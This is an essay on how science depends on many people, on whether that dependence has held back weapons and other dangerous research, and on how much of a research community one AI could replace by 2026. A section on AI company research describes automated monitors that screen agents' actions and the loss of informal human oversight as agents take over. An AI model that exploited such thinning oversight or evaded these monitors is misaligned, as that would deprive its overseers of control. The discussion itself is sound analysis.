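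Scientists depend on each other for reasons to believe things as well as for labour. The philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence* examines how people rely on others' work for beliefs whose grounds they cannot check themselves. His main example was a 99-author physics article from 1983 on charmed particles. One participant told him that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment, and Hardwig noted that many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the article.

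A traditional view is that a person knows something only if she has the evidence for it. By that standard, none of the 99 physicists knew their own result. Hardwig thought this was absurd and saw two alternatives. Either a physicist can know the result without having most of the evidence, because she has good reason to think her colleagues have it, or the group knows something that no member knows. He thought the second might be easier to accept, because it keeps the requirement that a knower have the evidence. In a later paper he stressed that such knowledge depends partly on character, since a physicist must trust her colleagues to be honest as well as competent.

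In 2015, ATLAS and CMS, two particle physics collaborations at the European laboratory CERN, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle whose discovery they had announced in 2012. The article had 5,154 authors, and their names and institutions filled 24 of its 33 pages.

A Higgs boson decays almost at once, so physicists infer its mass from the particles it decays into. The two collaborations used decays into two photons and into four electrons or muons. Each had to decide which collisions to record, calibrate how its detector responded to each kind of particle, separate real Higgs decays from similar events, and fit a peak to the remaining data. An error in the calibration would shift the peak, and the people fitting the peak could not remeasure every component themselves.

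ATLAS obtained a higher mass for the Higgs boson from photons than from the four-particle decays, about 126.0 against 124.5 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a unit of mass in particle physics). CMS found the reverse, with 124.7 from photons and 125.6 from the four-particle decays. The discrepancies were small enough to be due to chance, and combining all four measurements gave 125.09 GeV with an uncertainty of 0.24. The two detectors have different designs, so each gave a partly independent check on the other. However, they share a collider and much of the theory used to interpret the data, and no other existing machine could repeat the work.

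The prediction had taken far fewer people. In 1964 three groups, six people in all, independently published the mechanism behind the particle: Robert Brout and François Englert, then Peter Higgs working alone, then Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble. If any one group had not published, the others still would have. Confirming the mechanism took thousands of people and nearly half a century.

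Even pure mathematics, which needs no collider, has results that took a community, such as the classification of finite simple groups. A group is, roughly, a set of symmetries that can be carried out one after another, like the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the ones that cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers cannot be factored into smaller numbers. The theorem states that each of them either belongs to one of three kinds of infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills more than 10,000 pages across several hundred articles.

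Daniel Gorenstein, who had organised much of the work to classify the finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that it was complete. One part of the proof, on a class called quasithin groups, relied on a long manuscript that its author had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. For about twenty years, other mathematicians had used a theorem whose proof was incomplete, because they trusted the specialists. The theorem turned out to be true, so their trust did no lasting damage, but most of them had no practical way to find the gap.

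A specialist who checked five pages of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups every working day would need about eight years, and probably no one has checked all of it. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a more unified proof, partly because the people who understood the first proof were growing old. Computers can also do some of the checking. In 2012, after six years of work, Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a version of one early part, the Feit–Thompson theorem, that a computer could verify line by line.

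The two cases have different implications for AI. The classification is too much for one person mainly because it takes so much reading time and memory, and an AI could have plenty of both. The Higgs measurement would still need a collider 27 kilometres around, and people to pay for and maintain it. An AI might do all the analysis, but its conclusions would depend on whoever controlled the collider. Outsiders would depend on the AI much as other mathematicians depended on the group theorists, and Hardwig's question about character would apply to a single system.

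### Replaceable, insufficient or unimportant

Individual scientists are probably replaceable for most obvious and important discoveries, at least if a delay of some years does not matter. This is much less safe to assume for minor results or for discoveries that nobody expected. Replaceability also gives little protection against dangerous research, since one scientist's refusal is less effective when others can do the same work.

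The claim that individual scientists are unimportant has little support. Kelvin matched the discoveries of 30 other people, and the death of a star scientist changes both how much her co-authors publish and which newcomers enter her subfield. Ortega may have been right that science needs many ordinary researchers, but that doesn't make them interchangeable with the best ones. An AI's ability can therefore matter a great deal even though science is a collective enterprise.

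The objection depends on the claim that individuals are insufficient, which is stronger for working technologies than for ideas. In 1909, Fritz Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol demonstrated a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which eventually changed both farming and the manufacture of explosives. To turn the laboratory process into an industrial one, Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF had to build equipment that could withstand very high pressure, and Alwin Mittasch's team ran thousands of tests to find a cheap catalyst. Haber's contribution was essential, but he could not have supplied a country with fertiliser or munitions by himself.

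A theorist can come much closer to working alone. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, mostly in secret. He still started from other mathematicians' results. A reviewer later found a serious gap, which Richard Taylor helped him repair. So even this famously solitary success involved a community before and after those years, although nobody else had to approve the work during them.

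Wiles could not have started his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without the existing literature, but with it he could do nearly all the remaining work himself. The same is true of anyone who takes the last step towards a dangerous technology. History is good evidence that no individual could have produced a whole transformative programme from the beginning, but weaker evidence that no individual could finish one after others had published most of it. Whether one person could finish probably depends more on how much work is left, and whether it needs equipment that other people control, than on how many people contributed in the past.

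## Whether needing many people has stopped dangerous research

How much safety we would lose by removing the need for cooperation depends on how well that need has prevented dangerous research so far. In two of the largest cases, it gave little protection. The United States ran an enormous secret nuclear weapons programme, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological one. People left and leaked information, but both programmes still produced weapons. Scientists have held back from dangerous work a few times, but under very different conditions.

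### A project that lost workers every month

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project before the war ended, or roughly one American in 250. He used a once-secret personnel report, which shows that the project had 125,310 employees at its peak in 1944. The usual figure of a hundred thousand is too low, partly because it misses the many people who left and were replaced.

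At Hanford, in Washington State, where the project made plutonium, about 15 per cent of the construction workers resigned in an average month, and managers dismissed about another 5 per cent. About a quarter of those who resigned were ill, and others were moving away, had found another job or disliked the conditions. The reasons given in the report cover all the resignations, and none of them is an objection to atomic bombs.

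Few of these workers could have objected, because they didn't know what they were building. The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* article on why people joined quotes Bill Wilcox, who asked at his Oak Ridge job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret. The project told most people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. According to the Nuclear Museum, senior scientists at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, wore white badges that admitted them to lectures on the whole project, while censors read everyone's mail. Shapin points out in *Loose Talk* that the army also restricted what many elite scientists knew, although they were civilians used to fairly open discussion.

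The earlier toy calculation treated a single refusal as enough to stop a project. At Hanford, people resigned constantly and the managers hired replacements.

### The scientists who knew

Almost all the scientists who knew that the Manhattan Project aimed to build an atomic bomb stayed. In *Retrospective*, an obituary of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Rotblat had joined because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. Late in 1944 it became clear that Germany had no bomb, and he left before Christmas.

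Rotblat's departure did not slow work on the bomb. American officials nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone, according to an archive note at Digital Commonwealth. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a Pugwash history blog, adds that there was a thick dossier accusing him of being a spy, and that his belongings vanished on the train journey home. Other physicists could do his work, and they could not know that he had left on principle. He first explained his decision publicly forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985).

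Rotblat later recalled that colleagues had stayed on the Manhattan Project because they were curious about the science, hoped to shorten the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. The project's directors needed the consent of the people who understood it, and they got it. Many of those people had fled fascism or had relatives at the front.

Leo Szilard made a larger protest. He had helped persuade the American government to take atomic weapons seriously in 1939, but by 1945 he wanted to prevent their use against Japan. On 4 July he sent a draft petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his covering letter, he reminded them that people blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). On 17 July, the day after the first test bomb exploded, Szilard and 69 co-signers at the project's Chicago laboratory signed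 *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945).

Szilard gave the petition to the physicist Arthur Compton, who sent it through Colonel Kenneth Nichols to General Leslie Groves, the project's military director. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret, and neither the Secretary nor President Truman saw it. Groves had meanwhile been looking for grounds to act against Szilard, and on the date of the petition's covering letter he wrote to Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Seventy informed people had objected together, but the project no longer needed most of them, and their petition had to go through Groves, who ran the project.

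### What the leaks achieved

The Manhattan Project was much better at continuing its work than at keeping it secret. Counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which someone passed classified information to an unauthorised person, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the official history described in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were all giving information to the Soviet Union, and so was Oscar Seborer, an army technician whose role became public only in 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that officials writing in 1944 nevertheless believed they had stopped any serious spying.

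None of this stopped the American bomb, but it helped the Soviet Union build its own, which it tested in 1949, probably a year or two earlier than it otherwise would have. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly. Perhaps a second nuclear power did restrain the first, but that is a very different kind of protection from preventing the weapon. The Soviet project also found the people it needed, about 600,000 by one estimate that Wellerstein mentions.

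### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a harder test than a weapons project in a democracy at war, which most informed people might be expected to support. The Soviet programme ran mostly in peacetime and broke a treaty that the government had signed, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and production of such weapons. The Soviet Union, and then Russia, violated it for nearly two decades. Nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some officially belonged to the Academy of Sciences or the ministries of health and agriculture, and others to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation.

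According to FAS, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, including one or two thousand scientists who were experts on deadly pathogens. Western governments suspected something was going on. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years.

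Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. He was the first person so senior to defect and talk about it, about fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief, defected in 1992 and gave further details.

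The defections gave Britain and the United States specific evidence with which to confront Soviet leaders, and the two sides exchanged visits to some sites in 1991. The next year President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to offensive research. But according to a 2012 history quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*, his order was "not obeyed". FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the work of Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who call the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" because outsiders do not know what has happened inside three military facilities since 1992.

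More than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left after the Soviet Union collapsed. The two defectors' effect on the programme's decline is hard to separate from that of the state running out of money, and the collapse may well have mattered more. The defectors were probably the main reason the world learned about the programme, but a smaller part of the reason it declined.

Many specialists cooperated partly because refusing was risky in a police state, and partly because Biopreparat offered good scientists pay and equipment that were hard to find elsewhere. Many also seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think an American disinformation campaign may have strengthened that belief. Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project for a similar reason, and he left when that reason disappeared. Biopreparat scientists had no comparable way to find out that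 the United States had ended its programme.

### The pause in genetic engineering

While the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, partly to exploit the new methods of genetic engineering, several of the inventors of those methods were asking for a pause. The methods produced recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Biologists worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus might escape and spread.

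In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the risks were better understood. By most accounts, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments of greater estimated danger, and advised against a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants.

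The scientists held back even though they had a professional interest in going ahead. Holding back was also fairly easy. The strictest part of the pause lasted less than a year, few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those laboratories relied on public money. There was little commercial pressure, since Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first major company in the field, until 1976. The experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, and the government relaxed the rules within a few years. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a scientific community can pause its research, but not that pausing has prevented a disaster.

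The letter did not restrain the Soviet weapons programme, whose managers had good reason to welcome a pause by others. A community's agreement restrains only people who care about the community's opinion, and here those were largely the people least likely to build a weapon.

### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

The closest recent parallel is the warning against mirror life, which Nielsen uses as an example of scientists giving up their own work. In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large US government grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away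 without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

Since the warning about mirror life, scientists have met in Manchester and Paris. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), on the Kazakh news site kz24.news, reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board issued its own warning in 2026. In July of that year the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and another conference took place in Singapore on 28 September. *The Economist* has called for governments to refuse funding for the work, monitor orders for unusual biochemical components and restrict AI systems that might help with it.

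Mint says the moratorium has held so far and gives five conditions that made this possible. The field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability. The community was small enough to coordinate, no state had tied its competitive position to developing the capability first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. The article suggests that all five were necessary, though one case can't establish that. The list fits the history of weapons programmes, where a state had usually decided it needed the result.

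A stronger reason for caution is that nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. The 2024 group thought the capability was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) puts it at 10 to 30 years. Scientists who give up a distant goal lose much less than those who are a few months from a result. The restraint will only really be tested if the last steps become easy enough for a small laboratory that never signed any commitment.

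It may also be hard to agree on where to stop. Ireland (2026), in *"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"*, finds wide agreement among experts that nobody should build mirror life, but reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, and most critics of mirror life want that research to continue. A ban on building the organism could therefore leave researchers free to develop much of the knowledge needed to build it. The danger is also uncertain. British government advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

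### He Jiankui

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui needed far fewer people than a weapons programme does. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing had said that such births would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed, and neither condition had been met. The twins could have been protected from HIV by ordinary means, so they bore the risks of the editing for very little benefit.

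He Jiankui's experiment clearly violated a norm that nearly all of his colleagues accepted, though it did not threaten the world. He still needed embryologists, volunteer couples and medical staff. Investigators in Guangdong province found that he had used a forged ethics certificate, so some of the people he needed may have thought that others had already approved the project.

A few foreign scientists also knew something of his plans. At least one, Matthew Porteus of Stanford University, tried to talk him out of it. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of a pregnancy by email and disapproved, but did not alert the public. It wasn't obvious who they should have reported it to, and each could reasonably have thought he could only offer advice.

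A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. These punishments may have deterred others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, and Russia's health ministry said that it was too early to allow this. Because Rebrikov announced his plans in advance, officials had time to respond before anyone was pregnant, whereas He Jiankui's colleagues and government could only punish him after he had acted.

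### The odds that somebody talks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that conspiracy theories about faked moon landings and hidden cancer cures would need implausibly many people to stay silent. His model can also serve as a rough test of the idea that large secret projects are safer because someone will speak out.

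If *N* people know a secret and each independently has a small chance *p* of exposing it in any year, the chance that somebody exposes it within *t* years is about 1 − exp(−*Npt*). With *p* at 4 in a million, about the lowest value Grimes obtained, a three-year project involving 100,000 people has about a 70 per cent chance of exposure. With 100 people, the chance is about 0.1 per cent.

Grimes's published equation is slightly different, 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]), and gives about 63 per cent for the larger group. It uses the chance of at least one exposure in a year as the yearly rate of exposures, so the rate can never go above one. Under that equation, a million people who were each very likely to talk would still have a 5 per cent chance of keeping a secret for three years. The simpler formula doesn't cap the rate, and the two agree closely for small groups.

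Everything depends on *p*. Grimes estimated it from three scandals that insiders had brought to light: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, misleading forensic evidence from the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, then worked out the *p* that this implied. The surveillance and syphilis cases gave about 4 in a million, and the FBI case gave about 245 in a million. Here is the chance of exposure over three years at both ends of that range:

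| People who know the secret | *p* = 4 in a million | *p* = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 77% |
| 100,000 | 70% | nearly 100% |

The answer for a project with 2,000 informed people could therefore be almost anything. The conclusion about very small groups is more reliable, since 100 people would probably keep their secret for three years at either rate.

Statisticians criticised the model soon after it appeared. A commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that when the number of conspirators shrank over time, Grimes's curves showed the probability that the secret had already come out falling, which is impossible. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) for those cases, which left his results for groups of constant size unchanged. Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody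 could get a general value of *p* from three examples that differ by a factor of more than 50. The journal's handling editor replied that Grimes had used the lowest value and discussed its limits, and that three estimates were better than none.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes deeper objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that haven't. He also treated whole institutions as conspirators, including all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency, although far fewer people would have known about PRISM. The first error makes people seem more likely to leak than they are, and the second makes them seem less likely. Grimes chose high numbers deliberately, to favour the conspirators, and thinks this outweighs the bias in his sample. He may be right, but the data can't settle it.

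Hagen also questions whether exposure is the same as failure, since many plots need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. This is the most important criticism for anyone worried about dangerous research. As a rough comparison, if the Manhattan Project had employed its peak workforce for three full years, its 1,500 known leaks would mean an annual leak rate of about 0.4 per cent per employee, roughly a thousand times Grimes's lowest *p*. Most of the American public still knew nothing about the project when it finished.

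The Tuskegee study's researchers published their findings in medical journals, as Hagen points out, so any doctor who read them could have learned that the men were going without treatment. Penicillin was an established cure for syphilis by the late 1940s, yet the study continued until 1972. Most of the people who saw the findings did not object, and those who objected inside the Public Health Service could not stop the study. Peter Buxtun, who worked there, complained to his superiors in the 1960s without success. The study ended soon after he gave the story to the press.

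### When refusal can stop a project

People who know what a project is for may approve of it, as most of the informed scientists at Los Alamos did, at least while they feared a German bomb. The need for cooperation therefore prevents only projects whose aims most of the necessary people would reject, given what they believe about their enemies. In a war or an arms race, those people may accept a great deal, and the government that employs them controls much of what they hear.

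How easily a project can replace people who refuse may matter even more. In the earlier example of twenty informed people who each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse was 64 per cent. If the project has two qualified candidates for each of the twenty posts, and they decide independently, the chance that any post stays empty is only about 5 per cent. With three candidates per post, it is about 0.25 per cent. An AI that could do any of these jobs would be an extra candidate for all twenty posts.

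This helps to explain why the mirror-life scientists, who all stopped at about the same time, had more influence than Rotblat, who was one of many capable physicists and quit by himself. Their advantage will shrink as more people learn the methods. The timing of a refusal also matters. Szilard's petition would have been more of a threat in 1942, when the project still needed its Chicago scientists to find out whether a chain reaction would work.

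Outsiders can act on a warning only if it reaches them in time and they have some power over the project. In the 1970s, the agency that funded American biologists could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. British and American officials had good information about Biopreparat from 1989, but they could not enter the Soviet defence ministry's laboratories without permission. The scientists who heard about He Jiankui's plans had some time but no clear authority to turn to. A rule requiring laboratories to register such experiments with a regulator would have given them one, although a scientist willing to forge an ethics certificate might also have lied on the form.

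This evidence is incomplete because the historical record includes the dangerous projects that found enough willing people, but seldom those that a director abandoned because he expected too many refusals, or that nobody proposed. After the Second World War, some German physicists implied that they had held back from building an atomic bomb for moral reasons. Most historians doubt it, and such claims are hard to check even for a famous programme. The need for cooperation may have stopped more projects than are known, particularly by private groups that could neither conscript people nor appeal to their patriotism. It has been much less reliable at stopping governments determined to get a weapon.

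## How much of a research community's work one AI system can do in 2026

Governments that badly wanted a weapon have usually found enough people to build it. Whether they will soon need far fewer people depends on how much of the work AI can do. As of September 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had claimed to have an AI that could replace a research community. Both reported that AI was doing a rapidly growing share of their research, while people still chose the problems and judged the results.

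### What two AI companies report about their own research

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would be able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

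By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent's running time each) for every human workday. Running time is a poor measure of work done, because a researcher can run four agents and discard the output of three. Success rates are more informative. An AI classifier that judged whether OpenAI's agents had done what researchers asked found that success generally became more common between January and July. But a human had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

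If a week of research consisted of five such tasks in a row, each with an even chance of succeeding without help, only about 3 per cent of weeks would need no human help. This is a rough illustration, because real tasks are not independent and a stuck agent may need only a one-line hint. It still suggests a large gap between an intern and a researcher who can work alone for months.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But they may be losing touch with some of the work in between. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. An engineer who fixes other people's experiments also learns what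 they are running, so a laboratory can unintentionally lose some informal oversight when agents do the fixing.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

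Anthropic based these figures on its own models' ratings of Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders have to take much of the measurement on trust. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had already reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and did not think the evidence adequately supported the report's conclusion. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, and METR thought its sample was too small and its questions too coarse. Work records avoid some of these problems. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it, which is a good reason not to dismiss 26 per cent as small.

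The steps that people still do limit how much faster research can become. Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, if a share *f* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest stayed the same, research would speed up by only about a third. If 90 per cent became ten times as fast, research would become about 5.3 times as fast, and people would spend more than half of the remaining time on the last 10 per cent. Anthropic's percentages describe types of work, not hours, so neither result is an estimate for the company. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

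A reviewer who must approve every change can still stop the work, much like the ten irreplaceable people on the minister's project. But a company that wants to go faster has an obvious reason to automate her job next. In one scenario that Anthropic describes, people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Choosing 100 employees for their loyalty would be much easier than choosing 10,000.

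In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a human. The monitors may well catch things a busy colleague would miss, but they are a very different safeguard from a large staff that sees the work every day.

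Both companies describe AI that does much of the building while people choose the problems. This is less reassuring about a project that a person directs than about an AI pursuing its own aims, because the minister already knows what he wants and a few loyal experts could judge the results for him. An AI that can do all the engineering but has poor scientific judgement could replace most of his staff, though it could not run the programme by itself.

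### The enzyme system that Claude found

In late September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) made a much stronger claim about an AI's contribution to biology, announcing that Claude had discovered the enzyme system autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Researchers asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in roughly 21 hours. They narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. It saw that they resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists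 turned into a gene-editing tool. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they consider the discovery more than a fast database search. Ordinary software sorts genetic sequences by features that its designers chose in advance, so it misses other oddities. A human expert can notice them but cannot read billions of sequences. The session transcripts show that Claude identified the new family by examining the DNA directly and recognising that the repeats were unusual. This is good evidence that Claude noticed the pattern during the search and that nobody had told it to look for it.

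People still did a good deal of the work. They chose the family of enzymes, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists carried out all the experiments. Those experiments showed that the repeats produce a series of separate short RNAs, as a CRISPR array does. Nobody yet knows what the system is for, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had found the reverse transcriptase. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and a partner gene as parts of a larger system.

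A few days later, Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. He says his group had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's result matched the group's work. Anthropic disputes his account, which the Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both sides may be describing honestly what they saw. The transcripts record what Claude did in those 21 hours, but not everything that shaped the model beforehand. If Anthropic had trained it on the Copenhagen conversations, the model might have found the repeats interesting partly because Mestre had. If not, this may be an ordinary case of multiple discovery. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so several groups were evidently working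 on similar problems.

Anthropic could help settle the question by searching its training data for the conversations and letting an outsider check the search. Someone could also rerun the analysis with a model whose training ended before Mestre first discussed his work with Claude. If that model found the same repeats, Anthropic's claim would look much stronger. Until then, other scientists depend on the company's word, much as they once depended on the specialists who said the classification of finite simple groups was complete.

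Even if Anthropic is entirely right about Mestre, "autonomously" describes only one stage of the discovery. Other laboratories had collected the viruses and sequenced their DNA, and earlier biologists had worked out what CRISPR repeats look like. A human discoverer would have relied on the same work and would normally still get credit for the discovery. But the finding is misleading as a measure of how much of the community one AI can replace, because the AI replaced weeks or months of an expert's work looking through sequences, but not the people who supplied the sequences or did the experiments.

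The dispute also bears on the dispersal of knowledge, because scientists who discuss unpublished results with a commercial AI may be giving one company knowledge that it could not get from the literature, depending on what the company keeps and uses for training. Mestre's complaint shows how this could happen but doesn't establish that it did.

### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that transformed the prediction of protein structures in 2020, learned from about 170,000 structures that other researchers had contributed to the Protein Data Bank. This shared databank, whose deposits Hill and Stein used to count scientific races, opened in 1971 with seven structures. Experimenters had to purify each protein, often get it to form crystals, and measure how it scattered X-rays. The databank's managers have estimated that repeating one such experiment would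 cost about $100,000 on average, so reproducing the structures AlphaFold learned from would cost something like $17 billion.

AlphaFold also depended on other people to show that it worked. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have predicted structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published, and the organisers have compared the predictions with the experimental results. Without those experimenters, DeepMind would have found it much harder to show that AlphaFold could do more than repeat known structures.

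AlphaFold's success therefore depended on the work of many researchers. But its database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and DeepMind could add each one without the agreement of the crystallographers, who had already made their data public. A crystallographer who disapproved of some use of AlphaFold in 2026 could complain, but she could not withdraw a structure she had deposited in 1995 from a model already trained on it.

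Past contributors have a strong claim to credit but very little power to refuse, while present contributors can refuse even if their part is small, like the technician whose machine makes the only available sample. The enzyme dispute is mostly about past contributors, so it is better evidence about who deserves credit than about whether anyone could have stopped the project. For the safety argument, the better test is how many people an AI still needs today, which varies a great deal between fields.

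### Where an AI still needs other people

In mathematics, an AI system needs very few people. A proof assistant, software that checks a proof line by line, can confirm a result or point to the error within seconds, so the AI can try again without asking anybody. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a single unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses a largely automated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones. He thinks it is an early example of a future in which mostly automated researchers produce results that people then have to understand. People would still have a role in that future, but only after the discovery, when it would be too late to refuse to help with it.

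Software is similar, because an AI can run its own code and see whether the tests pass. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that in under four weeks Claude sped up more than 30 openly available models for predicting and designing biological molecules, making them about four times as fast on average. Much AI research also consists of writing code and running it on chips, so the two companies' figures come from the kind of science in which a single AI researcher could appear first. The figures are much weaker evidence about chemistry or medicine.

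Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the natural sciences are different because experiments reveal mistakes slowly and often ambiguously. Their example is the search for solid battery electrolytes. A computer simulation of a candidate material takes hours and indicates only indirectly whether the material would be stable. Trying to make it can take months. Someone must then decide whether a disappointing measurement came from the material, the shape of the sample or a faulty procedure.

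Bisht and colleagues trace several weaknesses of current agents to how developers build them. Agents learn from published papers, which seldom mention unreliable reagents or failed attempts. A 2016 model that was trained on chemists' unpublished failures outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. Later training rewards the answers that human raters prefer, which pushes the model towards consensus views. Giving an agent more tools or a second agent as a critic doesn't supply the missing knowledge. In one analysis they cite, the underlying model explained far more of the variation in success than the software around it.

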